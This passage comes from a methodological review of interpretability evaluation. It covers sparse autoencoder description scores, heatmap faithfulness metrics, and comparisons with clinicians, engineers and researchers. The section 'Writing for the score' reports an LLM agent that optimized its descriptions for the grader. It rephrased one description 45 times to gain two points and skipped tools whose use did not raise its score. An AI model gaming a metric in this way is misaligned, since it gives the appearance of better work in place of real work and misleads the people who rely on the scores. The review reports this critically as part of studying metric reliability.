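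Sparsity may explain part of this, so the next table compares only autoencoders with about the same number of active latent features per token.

| Active latent features | τ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |
| Average | 0.17 | −0.03 to 0.36 |

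The average interval includes zero, so the description score may help little in choosing between equally sparse autoencoders. The association is clearest for the sparsest autoencoders. Each row has only 15 autoencoders and still mixes three language models, so the decline down the table is suggestive at best.

To find latent features that steer well, the researchers amplified each feature and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Selecting the features with the largest changes improved the steering score by 53% on average over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, the correlation between steering scores and description scores fell to about zero. Some of this drop could be statistical, since features that all steer well may have smaller differences in steering score to predict.

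The weak link between description scores and steering is expected, because the scores ignore the decoder. Shuffling the decoder's directions would ruin steering but leave every description score unchanged. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example of this mismatch in a single latent feature, which was for business competition but made the model write about war. A fairer test of an encoder's usefulness would have people choose latent features by their descriptions and then use them to detect something in new inputs.

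### Testing heatmap metrics

Meta-evaluations of heatmap metrics mostly test whether different metrics rank heatmap methods in the same order. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular faithfulness metrics correlated weakly. One metric's top-ranked method was often among the lowest-ranked on another, and some metrics depended strongly on settings their inventors had not documented. The paper recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree.

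*DocXEval* (2026) finds that faithfulness metrics agree less consistently for models that read documents. Five metrics gave strongly correlated rankings, and a sixth correlated with them at around 0.5 to 0.65. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, showed no correlation with the rest.

Two metrics can disagree without either being faulty, because some test only the order of the importance numbers and others test their size. Infidelity compares the change that a heatmap predicts with the actual change. In the four-point example, the heatmap of g was (12, 4, 4, 0). It correctly predicts that removing points 1 and 3 will lower g by 16. Doubling every number gives (24, 8, 8, 0), which wrongly predicts a fall of 32. Infidelity gets worse, but a test that removes points in order of importance gives the same result.

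Agreement between metrics is also weaker evidence when the metrics share a bias. Two perturbation tests that replace readings with zero share any bias the zeros introduce, so they may agree on the wrong ranking. Agreement between metrics that alter the input in different ways would be more convincing.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) concludes that methods from different papers can't be compared reliably, because studies use different replacement values, datasets and thresholds. It addresses this by fixing every setting in a shared software library. This makes scores comparable, but they could still be wrong, since every study would share the same bias. Chanin's requirement that rankings stay the same when interchangeable settings are changed is a better safeguard.

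Another test is to score a heatmap that is obviously worthless. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives an example for Average Drop, a metric that multiplies each pixel by its importance and measures how much the classifier's confidence falls. A heatmap with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so the confidence doesn't fall and the heatmap gets a perfect score. It is the heatmap equivalent of the description "any text". The same would happen with an encoder if a metric kept the highlighted readings and gave higher scores to heatmaps that left the code unchanged. Altering a fixed number of readings avoids the problem, because a uniform heatmap doesn't rank any reading above another and can do no better than chance.

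Chanin's procedure for rerun noise would work for heatmaps too. The shuffled versions of each heatmap are random, and so are the altered inputs that LIME and many versions of SHAP rely on. Redrawing both several times for the same curves would show how large a difference between heatmap methods must be to be reliable.

### Requirements that conflict

A metric should be independent of the decoder and should predict how useful an explanation is, but these goals conflict when the explanation is used for steering, which depends on the decoder. It is better to report an encoder score and a steering score separately, because an average would hide which one was low.

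Repeatability can conflict with coverage. Testing the same latent features on the same passages reduces noise, but it also repeats any flaw in the sample. If a description is too broad and the passages include none of the text it wrongly covers, every rerun will miss the error.

Explanations should also be both complete and brief. A description that listed every passage on which a latent feature is active would have perfect precision and recall on those passages, but nobody would learn anything from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine the two aims in one formula:

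log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

They prefer an explanation for which every small edit lowers this value. An extra word is then worth including only if it improves the fit by more than it increases the complexity.

For example, on 200 passages for the latent feature for words containing "buff", the judge got 74% right with the narrow description and 93% with the broader one. Fit can be measured by the number of bits needed to correct the judge's mistakes, which is about 165 for the narrow description and 73 for the broader one. Each word from a vocabulary of 16,000 takes about 14 bits to encode, so the saving of 92 bits justifies up to six extra words. With 2,000 passages and the same accuracies, it would justify about 65. The ideal length depends on how much data the description has to account for, so using a formula like this still requires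 judgement.

It also depends on how one measures complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, its length, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, "idioms" is a very short description, but a program that recognises idioms would be long.

The same conflict affects heatmaps, which may mark either the few input elements that are sufficient to produce the output or every element that contributes to it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that common perturbation metrics can penalise one kind of heatmap unfairly, because perturbing the input according to each kind removes a different amount of information. It proposes correcting for the expected information loss and plotting the score against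 the amount of information retained, which shows whether a method finds compact or broad evidence.

In *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) want altering the important points to change a classifier's prediction, its probabilities and the heatmap as much as possible, while changing the time series as little as possible. Their score combines four terms, each between 0 and 1, and the user sets the weight of each. Lower scores are better.

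The choice of weights can decide which heatmap gets the better score. For example, two heatmaps might differ only in how much the probabilities and the series change, with lower scores being better. Heatmap A scores 0.2 for the probabilities and 0.6 for the series, while heatmap B scores 0.5 and 0.2. With full weight on both terms, B is better, with a total of 0.7 against 0.8. With half the weight on the series term, A is better, with 0.5 against 0.6. Anyone who uses such a combined score should choose the weights before seeing the results and publish the separate terms.

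## Do the scores agree with domain experts?

Domain experts' ratings and automatic scores sometimes agree on which kind of explanation is better on average, but there is little evidence that they agree on individual explanations. Few studies have collected both for the same explanations, and the experts in them often disagreed with each other. In addition, most experts judge how plausible an explanation is, whereas the scores test how faithful it is.

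### What experts can and can't see

Domain experts can judge whether an explanation is plausible. A process engineer can tell whether a heatmap marks the stretch of a force curve where a fault occurred, but can't see whether the encoder used the marked readings. A physician can tell whether "acute kidney injury" is a sensible name for what a group of patients have in common, but can't see whether the latent feature stays at zero for other patients with the same injury.

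*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, cites work by Adebayo and colleagues in which some heatmap methods were insensitive to the network's parameters or to its training labels. A radiologist who approves such a heatmap for a well-trained network, however closely they inspect it, would have to approve much the same heatmap for a useless one. But perturbation scores have faults too, so a score isn't automatically right when it disagrees with a radiologist.

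Expert knowledge can even lead someone to predict wrongly when a latent feature will be active. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that a medical search system computes for questions and passages. One question asked what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking oral retinoids. The passage with the answer recommends testing blood lipids and liver function every three months, which a doctor would recognise as laboratory monitoring. But the latent feature described as "laboratory" was zero on this passage, which doesn't contain the word, and active on a passage about acne patients that does. A doctor would probably accept the description and then wrongly expect the latent feature to be active on both passages.

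Experts can test faithfulness if they use the explanation to predict what the encoder will do, but most studies ask for their opinions instead.

### The production line

Knab and colleagues compared their heatmaps with what engineers know about the manufacturing process. They examined where each method's heatmap is darkest for one faulty curve, whose final third departs from the usual pattern. The table shows their interpretation alongside the results of the perturbation test.

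| Method | Reading of one faulty curve | Perturbation test |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Marks the known fault | Clearly above random |
| SHAP | Marks the known fault | Clearly above random |
| Ensemble | Marks the known fault and some early readings | Clearly above random |
| LIME | Marks the known fault, with faint marks in the middle | Overlaps with random |
| LRP | Spreads importance over several segments | Overlaps with random |

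The two assessments agree on every method except LIME, but this could be due to chance. One method failed the visual check and two overlapped with the random reference, so the assessments would agree on four of the five methods 40% of the time even if they were unrelated.

LIME's heatmap looks right to an engineer, but its scores don't clearly beat those of a shuffled heatmap. One possible reason is that the visual check used one curve and the test used 138, so LIME may have done well on that curve and badly on many others. The overlapping boxes could also hide a real advantage. Knab and colleagues could have narrowed this down by reporting the latent shift for the curve they discuss.

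Knab and colleagues chose examples that outsiders would easily recognise as abnormal. An engineer can see the break in the pattern without a heatmap, so a heatmap that marks it adds little. They also had no panel of raters, and they found something useful in every result. They took marks on the fault as confirming a method, the ensemble's early marks as pointing to possible technical abnormalities, and LRP's scattered marks as offering insights for manual analysis. Since no result could count against a heatmap, this assessment isn't evidence that the heatmaps are good. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was mainly qualitative and that people couldn't interpret some of the explanations.

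### Heatmaps of patient records and scans

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison, using intensive care data. It scores ten heatmap methods for networks that read 48 hours of a patient's measurements and predict death, readmission or a long stay. The heatmaps explain the prediction rather than a code. For each method, the researchers altered the entries it ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed. They also checked whether those entries coincided with severe organ failure, as graded on the SOFA scale that doctors use. This second score is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance level.

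The table shows six rows of results for one of the five networks, averaged over tasks and datasets. TSR rescales gradients separately for times and variables, Dynamask learns a mask over the entries, and WinIT adds up the effects of removing entries over a window of time. Attention uses weights from inside the network.

| Heatmap | Change in prediction, entries replaced with a nearby reading | Change in prediction, entries deleted | Match with organ failure |
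|---|---|---|---|
| TSR | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.595 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.577 |
| Dynamask | 0.034 | 0.252 | 0.494 |
| WinIT | 0.032 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Attention | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.551 |
| Random | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.502 |

WinIT's heatmaps match organ failure best, but their perturbation scores are less than half of TSR's. Dynamask has by far the highest score when the researchers delete entries, yet its heatmaps match organ failure no better than chance. Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between this match and the perturbation score is about 0.3 with replacement and zero with deletion. On another network, the correlation with replacement is about 0.7. A researcher could therefore report good agreement with medical knowledge or none, depending on the network and the replacement value.

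A heatmap can be correct and still match SOFA poorly, because a network that predicts readmission may rely on measurements that have little to do with organ failure. SOFA is also only a stand-in for a clinician's judgement, and Yeo and colleagues call it coarse.

*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) had seven radiologists assess five heatmaps from a system that diagnoses a muscle disease. Only a minority called any of the heatmaps meaningful or fairly useful, and most described them as "not useful" or "not particularly useful". Their complaints included misaligned colour scales and misplaced highlights. A bad colour scale lowers the rating of an accurate heatmap. A misplaced highlight could come from an error in the heatmap or in the network, and a radiologist can't tell which.

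The study compared the heatmaps with reference masks, which outline the relevant regions, and with the radiologists' masks. It also compared the radiologists' masks with the reference masks. This last comparison is worth copying because it shows how closely a person matches the reference, and a heatmap can't reasonably be expected to match it more closely than a radiologist does.

### Do better-scoring heatmaps help people decide?

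Another way to involve people is to measure whether heatmaps improve their decisions. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 laypeople photographs with a classifier's label and confidence for each, and asked them whether each label was correct. Most participants also saw one kind of help, such as a heatmap or three similar photographs from the training data. Each participant's result is based on 30 photographs, some of which the researchers had altered to fool the classifier.

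| Help shown besides the confidence | Correct decisions, everyday photographs | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmaps in the fourth row are a control. They came from a program that finds the main object in a photograph without using the classifier, so they contain no information about how the classifier works. They were about as helpful as Grad-CAM's heatmaps. Without this control, a reader might have credited the Grad-CAM users' correct decisions to the explanation.

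Nguyen and colleagues then compared the participants' accuracy on each photograph with three automatic scores for its heatmap. One score checks whether the heatmap's highest point falls inside a box people had drawn around the object. The other two measure how much the highlighted area overlaps with the box. For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, the correlations with accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22, so each score accounted for at most about 5% of the variance in accuracy. In all other cases, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

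These results are often relevant to heatmaps in general, but they provide no evidence about perturbation tests. All three scores compare the heatmap with a box that people drew, so they measure a kind of plausibility. The correlations come only from photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, and as few as two participants saw each combination of photograph and heatmap. With two people, accuracy on a photograph can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and that much noise would lower the correlation even for an excellent score.

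A smaller experiment tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps made the correct decision 68.0% of the time, and the six who saw similar photographs did so 76.7% of the time. Heatmaps apparently weren't more useful to people familiar with them, but the groups were too small to establish much, and there was no control group without explanations.

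### Physicians' opinions of descriptions

Yeo and colleagues also had clinicians assess descriptions of their sparse autoencoder's latent features. Each feature responds to a few clinical variables over certain stretches of time, and a language model gave each one a short name, such as "Severe Metabolic Acidosis". Four hospital clinicians with at least ten years of experience rated 30 of these names from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful).

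The clinicians' average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and nobody gave a 1. Six names received a 2 from at least one clinician. A common reason was that the name specified a cause, such as cardiogenic shock, that the variables couldn't distinguish from other types of shock.

The clinicians agreed much less about individual names. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.11 to 0.47 between pairs of clinicians. This is partly because 78% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5, so the ratings varied little from name to name. The study is therefore decent evidence that most of the names are plausible, but poor evidence about which are better.

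The ratings also can't show that the names are faithful. The clinicians saw the same material as the language model that wrote the names: the three main variables, the link with mortality, and up to ten patient episodes on which the latent feature was active. An overly broad name would fit all of those episodes, so the ratings have the same weakness as the human studies that measure only recall. No clinician was asked to rate a name taken from a different latent feature. Many intensive care patients have several of the same problems, so a wrong name might have received a 3.

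A faithful name might even have received a lower rating. The three main variables of the latent feature named "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" are two measures of blood acidity and a type of insulin. Yeo and colleagues suspect the insulin appears because diabetic patients often have more severe acidosis. A name that mentioned the insulin would describe the feature more completely, but a clinician might find it odd.

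### Shared preferences without agreement on cases

In a second experiment, a language model wrote two short explanations of the predicted risk for each of 50 patients. One was based on the named latent features and the other on the entries that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. The same four clinicians and GPT-4o compared the two explanations without knowing which was which. For the question about faithfulness, they also saw the analysis behind each explanation. Each cell gives the number of patients for whom the explanation based on latent features won, lost or tied.

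| Question | Majority of clinicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Which text identifies clinical concepts better? | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do next? | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| Which is more faithful to the analysis behind it? | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

The clinicians' and GPT-4o's totals mostly agree in direction, but their judgments of individual patients hardly agreed at all. The kappa among the four clinicians was 0.04 for concepts, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for faithfulness. Between the clinicians and GPT-4o, it averaged between −0.03 and 0.08. Some of the disagreement comes from how the clinicians used ties. On faithfulness, one clinician called 45 of the 50 comparisons a tie and another called none.

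Yeo and colleagues report that when two clinicians both chose a side on the first question, they chose the same side 68% of the time. But all four clinicians preferred the texts based on latent features, in 60% to 91% of their choices. They would still have matched about 64% of the time if each had chosen at random with those preferences, so they shared a general preference but hardly agreed on which patients it applied to.

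Much of the preference seems to come from the wording. When the researchers removed the names and kept the variables, times and weights, GPT-4o's preference for concepts fell from 33–15 to 24–23. When a language model grouped the entries from Integrated Gradients into named concepts for each patient, Integrated Gradients won 39–11. Neither change affects the network or the numbers behind the explanation. The clinicians didn't repeat these comparisons, so we don't know whether their preferences would have shifted as much as GPT-4o's.

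### Physicians as judges

Bouchacourt and Brison used experts in a more informative way, by having five physicians read a description of a latent feature and a passage, then rate how likely the feature was to be active, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). They used 30 latent features and 30 passages, and the feature was active in half the cases.

The average of the five ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct answers and an AUROC of 0.92. It was right for 27 of the 30 passages. All three errors were active passages that the physicians rejected, so recall was 0.80 and precision was 1.00. With so few passages, the 95% interval for accuracy is wide, from about 74% to 97%.

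This tests faithfulness because the encoder supplied the answers, but the test was easy. Bouchacourt and Brison picked the latent features at random from the 60 with the best automatic scores, out of more than 2,000. A passage counted as active only if the latent feature was among the 20 strongest of the 64 active on it, which excludes the weak activations that descriptions tend to miss. The inactive passages did not closely resemble the active ones, so the perfect precision doesn't rule out descriptions that are too broad.

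A language model judge had an average correlation of only 0.44 on the same collection of texts. This doesn't show that physicians are better judges, because the model scored all the latent features that qualified, while the physicians saw only some of the best ones. The physicians' figure also comes from averaging five people, which cancels some of their errors.

The study has only about one passage per latent feature, so it can't give each description its own score from the physicians. It therefore shows that physicians can apply descriptions with high automatic scores, but it doesn't show whether they would do worse with low-scoring ones. The same design would answer that question with more passages and a wider range of descriptions.

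### Descriptions by interpretability researchers

Experts can also write the descriptions. If theirs are better, automatic scores should favour them. Parkhamchuk and Payne tried this with interpretability researchers, who know sparse autoencoders well but aren't experts in the subjects of the texts. The researchers described 27 latent features of Gemma 2 2B. They could write their own test texts on Neuronpedia and amplify a latent feature to see what it does. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the researchers' descriptions with those from EleutherAI's pipeline and from an agent, a language model that forms hypotheses and tests them with similar tools.

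| Writer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| EleutherAI's pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The researchers had the best score for only one of the 27 latent features. Three equally good writers would have had about nine each.

The researchers had written their descriptions to stricter criteria than the scores measure. A description had to cover most of the activations, fit in one or two short sentences, account for weak activations and edge cases, have clear boundaries, and state any effect on the model's output. Parkhamchuk and Payne had earlier applied these criteria to 50 descriptions from the pipeline and found that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the latent feature was about the next word, two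 were wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the long ones used 89 words to list days of the week and time expressions, where "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough.

Their main explanation for the low scores is that the judge can't apply careful descriptions. The strongest activations often suggest a neat pattern, but more than 98% of activations are weaker and much noisier. A description that covers them needs qualifications, and these confuse the judge.

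One example strongly supports this. The pipeline described a latent feature as "The phrase 'so far'", and this description scored 97.5% on detection. The researchers' description covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates the latent feature. It scored 59%. If half of the test passages were active, the pipeline's score means that at least 95% of the active ones fit "so far". A competent judge should have accepted those under the researchers' description too. The extra phrases could have lowered the score by only a few points unless many of the inactive passages contained them, so inaccuracy can't easily explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

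In another case, the researchers wrote that a latent feature predicts a next word related to applications, while the pipeline described the feature's inputs. The researchers' description scored 55% and the pipeline's scored 85.5%. The researchers' description may be more useful to someone who wants to know what the latent feature does, but its low score is correct because detection tests only the encoder.

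The simplest rival explanation is that the researchers were less accurate. One of their descriptions, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Parkhamchuk and Payne note that it was accurate in manual testing. But if the researchers mostly tested texts they had written to fit the description, the testing would favour narrow descriptions, as generated texts do. The judge may also have misread the description, and the scores don't show which happened.

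Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the latent features limit the scores, because many have no pattern that fits into one sentence. This could explain why the agent, despite its tools, did no better than the pipeline, but not why the researchers did worse on the same latent features. For the five latent features whose activations fall mostly on a single token, which should be the easiest to describe, the researchers averaged 70.0% and the pipeline 89.5%. That 19.5-point gap is larger than for any group with more varied activations.

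The embedding scores, which don't depend on a judge's answers, are some evidence in the researchers' favour, because the researchers scored only 1.6 points below the pipeline. However, all the writers scored about the same on the embedding test, so it may just be insensitive.

The study covers only 27 latent features from one layer of one autoencoder. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the automatic descriptions and graded everything. Delisle and Tan's results changed considerably when they swapped the writer and the judge, so a judge from another model family might have narrowed the gap. A better check would give both sets of descriptions to people and have them predict the activations, as the five physicians did.

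In *From Input to Output* (2026), by contrast, an automatic score agreed closely with two researchers experienced with sparse autoencoders, who rated the plausibility of 40 interpretations. The correlation between the two researchers' ratings was 0.87. One researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the automatic score's on 38 of the 40, and the other's matched on 37. The sample deliberately included low, middle and high scores, which makes agreement easier than it would be among similar explanations. Because the researchers rated plausibility, the result doesn't show that the score tracks faithfulness.

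### Writing for the score

The agent in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study could see its own scores and learned to optimize for them. For one latent feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its description 45 times to gain 2 percentage points, without investigating further. It rarely used the tool for amplifying latent features, because describing a feature's effects doesn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its descriptions became more like the pipeline's.

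A simple script did better than both the agent and the pipeline. It wrote descriptions in several ways and kept whichever scored highest. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that every approach they tried tended towards gaming the score instead of producing better explanations.

Some of these gains may be luck. If rephrasing changes a score at random, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of 45 versions will beat the average by about 2.2 points even if all are equally good. Scoring the chosen description again on new passages would remove this advantage. Its style may still suit the judge, so the final test should also use a different judge.

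Writing descriptions to raise the score also affects comparisons with experts. A writer who has optimised a description for detection will outscore an expert who hasn't seen the test, even if the expert understands the latent feature better. The researchers and the agent should either have had the same feedback or both have worked without it.

### How to design a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs expert ratings and scores of the same explanations, with controls for both. For the force curves, engineers would mark the readings they consider abnormal before seeing any heatmap. They would then rate heatmaps, shown in random order and on the same colour scale, without knowing the method or the score.

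Some of these heatmaps should be the same controls that suit the perturbation test. If engineers rate a heatmap shifted along the curve nearly as highly as the original, their ratings contain little information. If they also give nearly as high a rating to a map of the readings furthest from the average normal curve, they are rewarding heatmaps for marking whatever looks unusual.

The natural control for a description is one that belongs to another medical latent feature, since physicians would easily reject a description about football. The physicians should predict activations as well as give opinions, on passages that include weak activations and near misses. With 60 descriptions and 20 passages each, every physician would make 1,200 predictions. At 15 seconds each, that takes five hours, which is a lot to ask but not impossible. Each description would then have a detection score from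 the physicians and one from a language model on the same passages.

The agreement between experts limits how well any score can match them. If both the score and the ratings contain random error, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is stable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* put it at 0.18 for detection on one language model. The clinicians' kappa values suggest a reliability of about 0.3 for one person's ratings. Even if the score and the experts agreed perfectly apart from random error, the observed correlation would be only √(0.18 × 0.3) = 0.23. A researcher could easily mistake such a low correlation for evidence that the score is worthless.

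Averaging repeated measurements raises the highest correlation one can expect between the scores and the clinicians' ratings. Averaging about 14 detection runs would bring the score's reliability to 0.75, and averaging four clinicians' ratings would bring their reliability to about 0.63. The limit would then be 0.69. A study should report both reliabilities next to the correlation so that readers can see how close the correlation is to the limit.

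The correlation should be calculated across individual explanations, because averages can match even when the individual values don't, as happened with the 50 patients. It should also exclude the controls. Most shuffled heatmaps will get both low scores and low expert ratings, so including them would raise the correlation without showing that either measure distinguishes good explanations from mediocre ones.

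The number of explanations also affects how precisely a study can estimate the correlation. With 30 explanations, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.60. A study needs about 85 explanations to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3.

The study should also publish the explanations whose scores differ most from the experts' ratings. If experts give a low rating to a high-scoring heatmap, the encoder may be relying on something irrelevant, such as sensor drift. A low-scoring heatmap that experts rate highly is more dangerous, because an engineer would believe it.
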